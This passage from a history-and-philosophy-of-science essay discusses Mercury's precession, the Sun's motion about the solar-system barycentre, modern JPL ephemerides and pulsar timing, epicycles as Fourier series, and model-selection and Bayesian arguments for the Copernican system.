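| Venus | 8.4 ± 4.8 | 16.98 | 8.61 |
| Earth | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 10.45 | 3.84 |
| Mars | 1.36 | 5.55 | 1.35 |

Hall's altered exponent matched the orbit of Mercury, from which he had derived it, but it gave Venus and the Earth about twice their true excess precession and Mars four times. The observations of the 1890s were too rough to show this. By 1903, the Moon's motion had ruled out the change.

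Albert Einstein explained the excess in November 1915 with general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. In this theory an orbit turns by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per circuit, where c is the speed of light and a is half the orbit's long axis. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035″ a circuit, or 43″ a century. Astronomers at the time put the excess at 45″ ± 5″ a century, according to *Tests of General Relativity* (2017). The formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit. An earlier version of his theory had given 18″ a century.

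Le Verrier used the same method for Uranus and Mercury, and in 1859 nothing about Mercury's 38″ showed that this time the law was at fault. Half a century of failed searches for a cause made a fault in the law more likely, but only a better theory settled the matter. Even so, Newton's law accounts for 532″ of Mercury's precession, and the 43″ is only the remainder. General relativity leaves the 532″ almost unchanged, because its predictions approach Newton's wherever gravity is weak and speeds are low.

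Newton's theory is therefore also a less correct model, but astronomers still use it where the error is too small to matter. General relativity turns Mars's orbit by an extra 1.35″ a century, which shifts the planet, as seen from the Sun, by about a quarter of an arcsecond at most. Tycho's instruments could not have detected a shift a hundred times larger. Most countries based their official planetary tables on the work of Newcomb and his colleague George Hill until 1984, almost seventy years after Einstein's paper. Astronomers can also use Einstein's theory to calculate the size of Newton's error in advance and check whether the simpler law is accurate enough.

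## If the Sun moves too, is the Sun-centred system correct?

By Newton's third law, Jupiter pulls the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls Jupiter. The Sun must therefore move too, so a system with a motionless Sun at its centre cannot be exactly right. The size of the error depends on how far the Sun moves, which a short calculation can show.

### The balance point of two bodies

Suppose a star of mass M and a planet of mass m are a distance a apart. The forces on them are equal and opposite, so M times the star's acceleration always cancels m times the planet's. One point on the line between them therefore never accelerates. It lies where M times the star's distance from it equals m times the planet's distance. This point is the barycentre, the common centre of mass. The two distances add up to a, so the star's distance from the barycentre is

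a × m / (M + m)

Murray and Correia (2010) show in *Keplerian Orbits and Dynamics of Exoplanets* that both bodies move round the barycentre on ellipses of the same shape, with the same period and always on opposite sides of it. The table applies the formula to the Sun and one planet at a time.

| Planet | Sun's mass ÷ planet's mass | Distance from the Sun (million km) | Sun's centre to barycentre (km) |
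|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 332,946 | 149.6 | 450 |
| Jupiter | 1,047 | 778 | 742,000 |
| Saturn | 3,498 | 1,427 | 408,000 |
| Uranus | 22,903 | 2,871 | 125,000 |
| Neptune | 19,412 | 4,498 | 232,000 |

The Earth hardly moves the Sun, but the barycentre of the Sun and Jupiter lies just outside the Sun's surface, which is about 696,000 km from its centre. If all four giant planets lined up on the same side of the Sun, the barycentre of the whole system would be about 1.5 million km, or 2.2 solar radii, from the Sun's centre. If Jupiter were on one side and the other three on the opposite side, their effects would almost cancel, and the barycentre would be near the Sun's centre. Because the planets' positions keep changing, the Sun moves in an irregular series of loops. Jupiter alone moves the Sun at about 12.5 metres a second, and astronomers have found many planets of other stars by detecting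 similar motions in the star's light.

### Newton on the centre of the world

In Book I of the *Principia*, Newton first worked out how bodies move when a fixed point attracts them. He then warned that such a force hardly exists in nature, because every pull is mutual. In Book III he applied this to the old question of what stands at the centre of the world:

1. He took as a hypothesis that the centre of the system is at rest. Everyone agreed on this, he wrote, though some put the Earth there and others the Sun.
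2. The bodies' pulls on one another cannot change the motion of their common centre of gravity. By his laws, it is either at rest or moving steadily in a straight line.
3. If it moved, the centre of the world would move too, which contradicts the hypothesis. The common centre of gravity is therefore at rest.
4. The Sun moves continually, as the planets change places, but never goes far from that point.

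Newton took the Sun to be 1,067 times as massive as Jupiter and 3,021 times as massive as Saturn. He put the common centre of gravity of the Sun and Jupiter just outside the Sun's surface, and that of the Sun and Saturn just inside it. He estimated that if all the planets were on one side of the Sun, the centre of gravity of the whole system would be barely one solar diameter, or two solar radii, from the Sun's centre. This is close to the modern figure of 2.2 radii, although he did not know of Uranus or Neptune.

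Newton concluded that neither the Earth nor the Sun could be the immovable centre, because both move. If some body had to be called the centre, he thought it should be the one towards which the others gravitate most, which is the Sun. His 1684 draft was more favourable to Copernicus, saying that the Copernican system was proved because the common centre of gravity always falls in the Sun or close to it. The two judgements are compatible. The Earth is about 150 million km from the common centre and the Sun never more than about 1.5 million, so Copernicus's choice of centre was at least about a hundred times closer than Ptolemy's. Smeenk and Schliesser describe Newton as defending a Copernican account of the planets while showing that the Sun moves.

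The weak step is the hypothesis that the centre of the system is at rest, for which Newton's only argument was that everyone accepted it. His laws hold equally well whether the barycentre is at rest or moving steadily in a straight line. It is actually following a curved path, because the solar system orbits the centre of the Galaxy, taking more than 200 million years per orbit. Folkner, Williams and colleagues (2014) report in *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* that observations of distant radio sources show a slow drift consistent with this orbit.

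### Corrections for a moving Sun

The Sun's motion changes Kepler's third law. The planet accelerates towards the Sun at GM/r², and the Sun accelerates towards the planet at Gm/r². Relative to the Sun, the planet's acceleration is the sum of the two, G(M + m)/r². The orbit as seen from the Sun is still an ellipse that obeys the area law, but its period T now depends on both masses:

T² = 4π²a³ / (G(M + m))

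Kepler's version has no m. Including it shortens Jupiter's calculated period by 0.05%, or about two days in 4,333. In practice, astronomers measure the period directly and use it to calculate the distance, so omitting m makes the calculated orbit about 250,000 km too small. This shifts Jupiter's predicted position by at most 13 arcseconds (″) as seen from the Earth, which is too little for Tycho to have noticed but several times larger than the errors of the best tables of 1900.

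The second correction arises when there are several planets. Newton's laws hold for positions measured from a point that does not accelerate, and the Sun does accelerate. An astronomer who measures everything from the Sun must therefore subtract the Sun's acceleration from that of every other body. If **r** is the arrow from the Sun to a planet and **s** is the arrow from the Sun to a second planet of mass m′, the second planet disturbs the first by

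Gm′(**s** − **r**)/|**s** − **r**|³ − Gm′**s**/|**s**|³

The first term is the second planet's pull on the first, and the extra term is the second planet's pull on the Sun. When Jupiter is at opposition, it pulls the Earth 1/18,500 as strongly as the Sun does. It also accelerates the Sun in the same direction, at 1/28,300 of the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. Only the difference, about 1/53,000, disturbs the Earth's orbit round the Sun. Without the extra term, the calculated disturbance would be nearly three times too large at opposition, and it would point in the wrong direction when Jupiter is on the far side of the Sun.

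### Do the planets orbit the Sun or the barycentre?

The Earth goes round the Sun even though the Sun moves. The Earth responds mainly to the Sun's gravity, wherever the Sun is, and the giant planets accelerate the Earth and the Sun almost equally, so the two move together. The school account is often corrected to say that the planets go round the barycentre of the solar system instead. This is exact for a star with one planet but misleading for several, because the barycentre is a calculated position and does not pull on anything.

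If the Earth instead followed a fixed ellipse around the barycentre, its distance from the Sun would change by up to 1.5 million km either way, depending on where the giant planets were. That 1% change in distance would change the sunlight reaching us by about 2%, but this does not happen.

Modern orbit calculations show how closely the Earth follows the Sun. In *Modeling the uncertainties of solar-system ephemerides for robust gravitational-wave searches*, Vallisneri, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared several ephemerides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The ephemerides agreed on the Earth's position relative to the Sun to about 3 metres, but on the Sun's position relative to the barycentre only to about 100 metres. The larger disagreement came from the estimated positions of the outer planets. Changing an outer planet's mass or orbit in the calculation moved the barycentre but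 hardly moved the Earth relative to the Sun.

For bodies far outside the giant planets' orbits, the barycentre is a better centre than the Sun, because the Sun and the giant planets pull on them almost like a single body at their common centre of mass. Newton used this idea for Saturn, whose orbit Jupiter disturbs noticeably. He put the focus of Saturn's ellipse at the common centre of gravity of Jupiter and the Sun, and estimated that the remaining error would hardly exceed 2′, apart from an error in Saturn's average speed.

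The choice between the Sun and the barycentre as the reference point matters most for comets. Suppose a comet is 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the semi-major axis of its orbit is 10,000 times the Earth's distance. It moves at about 4.2 km a second, 0.25% below escape speed. Jupiter's pull moves the Sun back and forth at 12.5 metres a second, which can raise or lower the comet's speed relative to the Sun by 0.3%. Calculating the orbit round the Sun could therefore make the comet seem to be escaping in some years and on a much shorter orbit in others. Measured from the barycentre, its orbit stays almost the same.

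The Earth and the Moon show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their barycentre lies inside the Earth, about 4,700 km from its centre. Newton noted that this point, rather than the Earth itself, follows the ellipse round the Sun. The Earth's monthly motion around the barycentre shifts the Sun's apparent position by about 6″ to either side.

### How astronomers make an ephemeris today

JPL's planetary ephemerides carry the letters DE, for Development Ephemeris, and a number. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, describe the general-purpose version that many astronomers still use. The newest file in the public directory of NAIF, the JPL group that distributes them, is DE442, from February 2025. The method is the same in outline for all of them:

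1. Estimate the position and velocity of the Moon and every planet relative to the Sun on one date.
2. Choose the Sun's own position and velocity so that the barycentre is at the origin and at rest.
3. Calculate the pulls between the bodies, with corrections from general relativity, and move them all forwards or backwards in small steps.
4. Work out from these orbits what each instrument should have measured, and compare this with the actual measurements.
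5. Adjust the starting values, and the masses of the asteroids, to reduce the differences, and repeat until the values settle.

The measurements include the travel times of radio signals to spacecraft, radar echoes from planets and laser pulses reflected by mirrors that Apollo astronauts left on the Moon. According to *Lunar Time Ephemeris LTE440* (2025), DE440 includes the Sun, the Moon, the eight planets, Pluto, 343 asteroids, 30 icy bodies beyond Neptune and a ring of additional mass in the same region. It also accounts for the slightly flattened shapes of the Sun and the Earth.

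Folkner and colleagues stated that the earlier DE430 was accurate to better than a metre for the Moon, a few hundred metres for the inner planets, tens of kilometres for Jupiter and Saturn, and several thousand kilometres for Uranus, Neptune and Pluto. At Neptune's distance, several thousand kilometres is about a fifth of an arcsecond. The orientation of the inner planets' orbits was accurate to within 0.0002″. The worst errors for Mars in sixteenth-century almanacs were 5°, about 90 million times larger.

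Later versions improved the orbits of Jupiter, with better data from the Juno spacecraft, and Saturn, with better data from Cassini. *Has Kronos devoured Planet Nine and its epigones?* (2026) reports that DE440 agrees with Cassini's distance measurements to about 3 metres. But JPL had fitted the ephemeris to those same measurements, and they test Saturn's distance more precisely than its position at right angles to the line of sight. JPL considers the formal margins of error from the fit unreliable and does not publish them. According to Vallisneri and colleagues, it judges accuracy by the remaining misfits and by comparing solutions made from different parts of the data.

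The JPL model DE441 deliberately omits a known physical effect, the friction between the Moon's liquid core and the solid rock around it. DE440 includes this friction, but nobody knows the core's starting motion exactly, and when the calculation runs backwards, friction makes the error grow until the result is useless. DE441 is less accurate for the present century, but it covers the years from −13,200 to 17,191, against 1550 to 2650 for DE440. It is therefore the better model for studying an ancient eclipse, even though it is physically less complete.

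### Fifteen metres

Astronomers do not need an exact barycentre to predict positions in the sky. JPL reports that adding distant icy bodies to the model moved DE441's barycentre by about 100 km relative to that of its predecessor, DE431. Folkner and colleagues had noted that a shift of this kind does not significantly affect the relative positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. *Updated IAA RAS Planetary Ephemerides-EPM2011 and Their Use in Scientific Research* (2013), which describes a Russian series of ephemerides, therefore recommends comparing different series by relative positions rather than by positions measured from the barycentre.

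Pulsar timing is an exception. A pulsar is the collapsed, spinning remnant of a star, and we receive a radio pulse from it each time it turns. Some pulsars are so regular that astronomers look for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, by checking whether pulses from many of them arrive slightly early or late. The expected shifts are about 100 billionths of a second or less. The Earth's motion makes pulses arrive up to about 500 seconds early or late over a year, so astronomers first calculate when each pulse would have reached the barycentre.

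The Sun is not a steady enough reference point for pulsar timing. Jupiter moves it by 742,000 km to either side of the solar system's barycentre, a distance light covers in 2.5 seconds. Pulse arrival times referenced to the Sun would therefore shift by 2.5 seconds either way over twelve years, 25 million times the expected gravitational-wave signal. According to *Fundamental Noise Processes in Pulsar Timing* (2026), the search for gravitational waves requires knowing the Earth's position relative to the barycentre to within 15 metres, the distance light travels in 50 nanoseconds.

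A constant error in the barycentre's position does no harm, because it delays every pulse from a given pulsar equally. An error in Jupiter's orbit is worse, because it makes the calculated barycentre oscillate over about twelve years, roughly the length of the observing records. In 2017 the North American collaboration NANOGrav found that its evidence for gravitational waves in eleven years of data depended on which JPL ephemeris it used. Jupiter's orbit was poorly measured because the Galileo spacecraft's main antenna had failed to open, and the resulting errors in the barycentre were about 50 metres, which light takes about 170 nanoseconds to cross. When Vallisneri and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, the evidence in that dataset disappeared. They expected better ephemerides and longer records to remove the problem.

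*Pulsar Timing Arrays* (2012) explains that pulsars can in turn be used to check the masses of the planets, because a wrong mass for Jupiter, for example, produces timing errors that repeat with Jupiter's orbital period.

### Can any body be the centre?

Directions in the sky are the same whether the Earth or the Sun is treated as stationary, and Newton noted that the periods and sizes of the orbits are also the same. General relativity seems to strengthen the point, because its equations hold in any coordinates. On this view, Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed only about where to put the origin of the coordinates.

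We can choose the Earth as the origin, but that does not make it special, since Mars or a comet would work equally well. Nor does it justify Ptolemy's system, because an origin at the Earth gives a version of Tycho's.

Every choice of origin also requires a correction for the origin's own acceleration, and the corrections differ greatly in size.

| Origin | Its acceleration (metres per second per second) | Main cause |
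|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.006 | the Sun |
| Sun | 0.0000002 | Jupiter |
| Barycentre | 0.0000000002 | the Galaxy |

A planetary calculation that uses the solar system's barycentre as its origin can ignore the correction for the origin's acceleration, because the Galaxy pulls the whole solar system almost equally. With the Sun as origin, the correction is small. With the Earth as origin, it is as large as the Sun's pull on the Earth, and it affects every planet and star in the calculation. The Sun's mass and position determine the correction's size and direction, so even an Earth-centred calculation of Saturn's path depends on the Sun's pull on the Earth.

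General relativity does not change this. In that theory, masses determine how space and time curve, and the curvature determines how bodies move. Changing the coordinates only relabels events, and the Sun remains 333,000 times as massive as the Earth. The theory does undermine the idea that the Sun, or the barycentre, is truly at rest, because the Earth and the Sun are both falling freely, and a freely falling body feels no acceleration. For satellites near the Earth, astronomers normally use Earth-centred coordinates, since the Sun pulls the Earth and its satellites almost equally. The Earth's daily rotation is different because it can be detected without looking at the sky, for example by watching the plane of a long pendulum's swing slowly turn relative to the ground.

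Pulsar timing also favours a moving Earth. Over each year, a pulsar's pulses arrive early and then late, by up to about 500 seconds depending on its direction. The Earth's orbit explains this whole pattern, whereas if the Earth were at rest, every pulsar in the Galaxy would have to move back and forth in step with our Sun, much as all five of Ptolemy's planets did.

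## Can epicycles fit any motion, and what does that cost?

An astronomer who insists that the Earth is at rest can still account for the pulsars by giving each one its own one-year circle, in step with the Sun. Circles can fit almost any motion in this way, so a good fit made with them is weaker evidence than it looks. There are two main ways to work out how much weaker.

### Circles that add up to a square

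In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), the philosopher of science Hanson argued against historians who blamed the failure of Ptolemy's astronomy on weak mathematical tools. Two equal circles that turn at the same speed in opposite directions move a point back and forth along a straight line. With more circles, the point can trace ovals, triangles and squares.

Epicycles can trace a square if a circle of radius 1 turns once in each period and carries a circle of radius 1/9 that turns backwards three times, then one of 1/25 that turns forwards five times, one of 1/49 that turns backwards seven times, and so on. At a corner of the square, all the radii point the same way and add up to a distance of 1.234 from the centre. In the middle of a side, some of them point inwards, and the distance is 0.872. The corner is therefore √2 times as far from the centre as the middle of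 a side, as a square requires. With ten epicycles, the corners fall about 2% short. Carman (2010), in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, draws a square with ten epicycles and the outline of Homer Simpson's face with 10,000.

Hanson's theorem applies to any path that a planet repeats, provided the path has no gaps and has a finite length. For any tolerance, however small, some finite number of circles will keep the model planet within that distance of the real one at all times. The sum of circles is a Fourier series, which builds a repeating quantity out of simple waves.

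We can also calculate each circle from the planet's motion. To find the one that turns five times in each period, we can picture watching the planet from a platform that turns at the same rate. From there, that circle's radius stands still, while every other radius makes a whole number of turns and averages to zero. The planet's average position over one period, as seen from the platform, therefore gives the circle's radius and starting angle.

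Some motions never repeat exactly because they combine several periods. The Moon goes round the Earth in about 27 days, while the long axis of its orbit turns once in about nine years. Gallavotti shows that circles can still reproduce such a motion if their speeds are combinations of the two basic speeds. Ptolemy's crank for the Moon is such a sum, with infinitely many circles, nearly all of them too small to matter. The equant can also be written as a sum of circles. This answers the historian Asger Aaboe's objection that Hanson's theorem did not apply to Ptolemy because the equant makes the motion uneven.

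According to Boccaletti, the nineteenth-century astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli was perhaps the first to say that Fourier series had brought epicycles back into astronomy. Brown's theory of the Moon uses the same kind of periodic terms, but gravity determined the size of nearly all of them, whereas an astronomer using only epicycles has to take every size from observation.

Circles can fit any finite record of a motion, but they cannot follow every motion forever. Henri Poincaré showed in the late nineteenth century that the series astronomers used for the planets do not in general converge, and later work found chaotic motions that no fixed set of periods describes. To fit a finite record, one can join its end to its beginning with a smooth curve, treat the whole as one period and find circles that match it. The resulting forecast repeats the past, which may have nothing to do with what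 the planet does next.

### An ellipse made of circles

Kepler's orbit can be built from circles too. Measure from the Sun, with the x-axis pointing to the planet's nearest point. As before, M is the angle the planet would have covered at constant speed. Kepler's rules give

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E, M = E − e sin E

If e is small, E is close to M + e sin M, and the square root differs from 1 only by about e²/2. Putting this value of E into the first two formulas, and dropping everything in e² and beyond, leaves

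x = a(cos M − 3e/2 + (e/2) cos 2M)

y = a(sin M + (e/2) sin 2M)

These describe a main circle of radius a, a shift of its centre by 3ae/2 away from the point nearest the Sun, and a small circle of radius ae/2 that turns twice as fast. This is Copernicus's construction for Mars. On a main circle of radius 60, he used a shift of 9 and a small circle of radius 3, which correspond to an e of 0.1. The modern value of 0.093 gives 8.4 and 2.8. Copernicus was trying to reproduce Ptolemy's equant and had no ellipse in mind, but his construction matches an ellipse to first order in e.

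The terms in e² add two more circles, one of radius 3e²/8 that turns forwards three times per orbit and one of radius e²/8 that turns backwards once. They also shrink the main circle by e²/2. The terms in e³ add another two circles, of radius e³/3 and e³/24. Each step multiplies the remaining error by about e or less, so for Mars the error shrinks more than tenfold. The table gives the largest errors for Mars as seen from the Sun, and its last column counts the numbers an astronomer would have to set to fit each circle separately.

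| Model of Mars's orbit | Largest error in position (share of a) | Largest error in direction | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circle centred on the Sun | 19% | 10.7° | 3 |
| With the shift and one small circle (Copernicus) | 0.9% | 10′ | 7 |
| With two more circles | 0.06% | 2′ | 11 |
| With another two | 0.005% | 0.2′ | 15 |
| Ellipse with the area law | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The 10′ in the second row is Kepler's gap of about 8′ for Mars, which the terms in e³ increase on the side nearer the Sun. Two more circles reduce it to 2′, about the accuracy of Tycho's observations. This agrees with Gearhart's conclusion that an epicycle or two would have been enough.

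The ellipse needs five numbers: its size, its eccentricity (e), the direction of its closest point to the Sun, the period, and a date on which the planet passed that point. Each extra circle needs two, a radius and a starting angle. An astronomer could calculate all the radii from e, but the result would just be a longer description of an ellipse. Circles fitted one by one can also match orbits that no ellipse can, such as one in which the small circle's radius equals the shift instead of being a third of it.

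A heliocentric version of Ptolemy's circle, with equal offsets and an equant, needs five numbers, as does Kepler's ellipse. Kepler therefore removed the 8′ error without adding any.

### What the scheme rules out

The claim that some combination of circles will match each planet's motion rules out almost nothing. Carman points out that a failed attempt can never refute it, because the right combination may still be undiscovered. Fourier's mathematics even guarantees that a matching combination exists for any well-behaved path.

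Ptolemy, however, took the speeds and starting positions of his circles from the observed circuits and backward runs, which restricted his choice. Carman shows that even this restriction rules out no path if an astronomer may add more circles. Subtracting the motion of the fixed circles from the observed path leaves another path. Fourier's method supplies circles for that path, and adding them to the fixed ones reproduces the original.

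Ptolemy's theory becomes testable when it connects the planets with the Sun. A planet with Mars's average speed that ran backwards twice as often would break his rule that circuits and backward runs add up to the number of years. No such planet exists in our solar system, because the rule describes how any outer planet orbiting the Sun looks from the Earth. Carman observes that this part of the theory could have failed, and that it succeeded because it reflects the Sun-centred arrangement.

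Ptolemy's physical account of the planets, in which their spheres fit inside one another without gaps, could be tested in a different way. It puts Venus's greatest distance at 1,079 Earth radii, so the Sun's least distance should be the same. Ptolemy had separately calculated from eclipses that the Sun never comes nearer than 1,160. The two figures differ by only 7%, and Carman calculates that Ptolemy's later numbers for Mercury would have reduced the difference to about 1%. A false account thus came close to passing a numerical test by luck. Carman nevertheless considers it refuted by the Sun's distance, though he notes that nobody in history made that argument. Copernicus even adjusted his own figures to agree with Ptolemy's distance for the Sun.

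The *Almagest* gives specific values for the model's parameters, so the model predicts one longitude for each planet on each date, and anyone could check the prediction. The model failed for the longitude of Mars and the apparent width of the half Moon. Hanson's theorem shows that Ptolemy's method could have represented the planets better, but the predictions came from the particular model he built.

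### Fitting the errors

Observations contain errors, and a flexible model fits those errors along with the motion. It therefore matches the existing data more closely but predicts new data less well, which is called overfitting.

Suppose an astronomer has 20 longitudes of Mars, each with a typical error of 2′, and fits them with an ellipse that has 5 adjustable parameters and with a set of circles that has 15. If both models can describe the true orbit and the errors are independent, a model with k parameters will on average miss the 20 old longitudes by 2′ × √((20 − k)/20) and 20 new ones, taken at the same points of the orbit, by 2′ × √((20 + k)/20). The ellipse misses the old data by 1.7′ and the new by 2.2′, while the circles miss the old data by only 1.0′ but the new by 2.6′. A model with 20 parameters would fit the old data perfectly and predict the new data even less accurately.

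The standard protection against overfitting is to fit a model to some of the data and test it on the rest, which statisticians call cross-validation. Crupi compares this with the way the Sun-centred theory derives some facts about the planets from others. But Kepler's vicarious hypothesis passed such a test even though it gave the wrong distances, because all the observations were of the same kind.

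### Akaike's price

In the 1970s, the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for overfitting without holding data back. For observations with errors of a known size, his criterion amounts to this:

score = (sum of squared misfits, each divided by the squared typical error) + 2k

A lower score is better. The score adds 2k because fitting k numbers lowers the misfit to the old data by k on average and raises the misfit to new data by k. In the example above, the ellipse scores about 15 + 10 = 25 and the circles 5 + 30 = 35, so the ellipse should forecast better although it fits the old data worse.

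The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied this criterion to Copernicus and Ptolemy in 1994. They argued that the Sun-centred theory includes the Earth's motion once, while the Earth-centred theory repeats it for each planet with numbers that could be set separately. For five planets, the Earth-centred theory therefore needs five extra speeds and five extra starting angles, though both theories need the same five ratios of circle sizes. These ten extra numbers add a 20-point penalty, so if the two theories fit equally well, Copernicus's should predict better.

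The size of the penalty depends on which family of models Ptolemy's belongs to. He tied those speeds and angles to the Sun, so his published theory has fewer than ten free numbers, and Akaike's criterion gives no reason to count the tied ones as free. The criterion also estimates accuracy on new data that resemble the old, whereas planetary tables have to forecast decades ahead.

Twenty points is also small compared with what a real misfit adds to the score. An error that varies between 8′ in one direction and 8′ in the other adds about 8 points per observation if the typical error is 2′. Over twenty such observations, Ptolemy's equal offsets would score about 160 points worse than the ellipse. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters, so Kepler's improvement did not depend on any penalty for complexity.

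### A Bayesian price

In Bayesian reasoning, flexibility counts against a theory in a different way. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories after some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that evidence. A theory that allows many outcomes must divide its probability among them, so when one of them occurs it gains less than a theory that concentrated its probability on that outcome.

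Take the epicycle radii of the three outer planets, which all stay parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun. If each radius could have pointed anywhere, the chance of its agreeing with the Sun to within 1° either way would be 2/360. For all three, the chance is

(2/360)³ = 1/5,832,000, or about 1.7 in 10 million

If the Sun-centred theory is true, this agreement has a probability of almost 1. Someone who at first thought that theory a thousand times less likely than an Earth-centred one, perhaps because of the arguments from falling bodies, should then favour it by more than 5,800 to 1. Including Mercury and Venus would make the coincidence over 30,000 times less likely still. The calculation assumes that every direction was equally likely and that the planets were independent, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

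Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* gives a general form of the argument, in which a theory unifies two facts if it makes one informative about the other. Myrvold measures the information as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which learning the first fact raises the probability of the second. For example, Mars circles the zodiac in 1.88 years and moves backwards every 2.14 years. If both Mars and the Earth orbit the Sun, the second figure follows from the first, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14. If the second figure had a 1 in 100 chance beforehand, the first gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information about it under the Sun-centred theory, and none under a theory with an epicycle whose period can be set freely.

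Myrvold proves that the support two facts give a theory equals the support each gives separately plus the amount by which the theory unifies them. Unification therefore counts as evidence even if we don't assume that nature is simple.

### What a rule costs

A follower of Ptolemy could reply that Ptolemy made the link with the Sun a rule of his theory. With that rule, the Earth-centred theory also gives the agreement a probability of almost 1, and the factor of 5.8 million disappears.

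Myrvold accepts this, and concedes that no historical record shows anyone holding the Earth-centred theory without the rule. But he argues that adding the rule makes the theory less probable to begin with. The Earth-centred theory with the rule is a special case of the general Earth-centred theory, so it can have only a share of the general theory's initial probability. If that share is one tenth, and the Sun-centred theory and the general Earth-centred theory started out equally likely, the evidence leaves the Sun-centred theory ahead by 10 to 1. If every arrangement of epicycles was equally likely at first, the share is 1.7 in 10 million, and the Sun-centred theory is again ahead by the full factor.

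The dispute is therefore about how natural the rule would have seemed before anyone had observed the planets. One argument for a large share is that the Sun is plainly special. Georg Peurbach, a fifteenth-century astronomer who kept the Earth at the centre, called it the common mirror and measure of the planets' motions. But a general belief that the Sun governs the planets is much weaker than Ptolemy's rule. It might lead an astronomer to expect each epicycle to turn at the Sun's speed, but the radius of Mars's epicycle could still have stayed at 90°, or any other fixed angle, to the Sun's direction. The belief also does not explain why the Sun is linked to the epicycle for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn but to the deferent for Mercury and Venus. A small share is more reasonable, although no calculation gives its exact size.

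Myrvold also considers the two theories with all their parameters filled in. Each then gives the known facts a probability of 1, so the theories differ only in how probable they were at the start. Comparing finished tables therefore could not settle the matter, and someone convinced by the physics of falling bodies could consistently go on rejecting Copernicus, though they should still have admitted that the coincidences counted in Copernicus's favour.

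None of this separates Copernicus from Tycho, whose system did not need the rule either and so paid nothing for it.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the value of unification this account captures. Myrvold (2016), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes theories that make facts informative about one another from theories that trace them to a common origin, and argues that only the first kind of unification in itself adds to the evidence for a theory. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, reply that his notion of evidence is too narrow and should include observations outside the range of facts a theory was meant to cover.

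Myrvold's other example is Newton's law. Suppose each of the six planets known to Newton had its own force towards the Sun, with its own strength and power of the distance. That makes twelve adjustable numbers, and we could learn nothing about the other planets by measuring one planet's orbit. A single force needs only two numbers. Since the orientation of one planet's orbit hardly changes, we can then work out the power for all six, and Kepler's third law follows. Anyone who prefers six forces can add a rule that they always act as one, but Myrvold remarks that it is then hard to see what it means to call them distinct.

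## Does predictive success show that a theory is true?

Akaike's criterion and Bayes' theorem can be used to compare theories, but not to decide whether good forecasts are a reason to believe a theory's claims about things nobody can see, such as the Earth's motion or an epicycle. Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for calculating and see no need to believe anything in it beyond its forecasts. Realists think a theory with a strong record of forecasts is probably true, at least roughly. Both attitudes have a long history in astronomy.

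### Saving the appearances

The best-known statement of instrumentalism is at the front of Copernicus's book. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who oversaw the final stage of its printing in 1543, added an unsigned note to the reader. He wrote that astronomers cannot discover the true causes of the heavenly motions, so their assumptions need not be true or even probable if the calculations agree with the observations. Many readers took this for Copernicus's opinion until Kepler named Osiander as the author in print in 1609.

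Osiander gave Venus's epicycle as an example of an assumption that could not be true. It implies that the planet looks more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which he thought all experience contradicted. Telescopes later showed that its apparent width changes about sixfold, but Venus looks too small for the naked eye to see the change.

Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, one of the Catholic Church's leading theologians, gave similar advice in April 1615. In a letter to Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had defended Copernicus in print, he wrote that Foscarini and Galileo would be wise to speak only hypothetically. They could safely say that a moving Earth accounts for the appearances better than eccentrics and epicycles do, but not that the Earth really moves. He added that showing that an assumption accounts for the appearances is different from showing that it is true.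 He accepted that the Church would have to reconsider how it read the Bible if someone proved that the Earth moved, but he doubted that such a proof existed.

Bellarmine's point about logic was sound, since Tycho's system gave the same appearances with the Earth at rest. But evidence can make a claim more probable without proving it, and his letter did not discuss how probable the Copernican claim had become.

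Duhem defended both men in *To Save the Phenomena* (1908). He argued that logic had supported them rather than Kepler and Galileo, and that most Greek astronomers had thought as they did. Historians have since challenged his account of the Greeks. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) points out that Ptolemy's discussion of the planets' order and distances makes sense only if he thought his circles were physically real. Recio's *La astronomía de Ptolomeo y el caso Galileo* (2017) argues that Galileo was continuing the main Ptolemaic tradition when he took the Sun-centred theory literally.

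### Believing some parts and using others

Astronomers could take different attitudes to different parts of a theory. Gardner's *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy* begins with the Babylonians, who forecast new moons and eclipses by adding and subtracting quantities according to fixed rules. No surviving tablet connects these rules to a picture of the universe, so the Babylonians may have had no theory to believe.

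Ptolemy took some parts of his theory more literally than others. He argued from physics that the Earth rests at the centre of a far larger sphere of stars, and he meant this literally. He also meant the Moon's distances literally, and used them to calculate the Sun's. In the *Almagest*, however, he said he had no way to find the planets' distances. In his theory of the Sun, he showed that a circle centred away from the Earth gives the same result as a circle centred on the Earth with a small epicycle. He called the two interchangeable and chose the first because it was simpler.

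Gardner infers from this choice that Ptolemy was making claims only about the angles we see. This is doubtful, because the two constructions also give the same path through space, with the same distances, so Ptolemy could have believed in the path and regarded the circles as two ways of drawing it. Gardner's overall conclusion, that Ptolemy was ambivalent or that the evidence is ambiguous, is safer.

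In earlier work on chemistry, Gardner found that scientists first used atoms as a convenient fiction and later came to believe in them, partly because new measurements determined quantities that had been indeterminate. Copernicus's system similarly determined the planets' distances, which Ptolemy's theory of longitudes did not.

### The no-miracles argument

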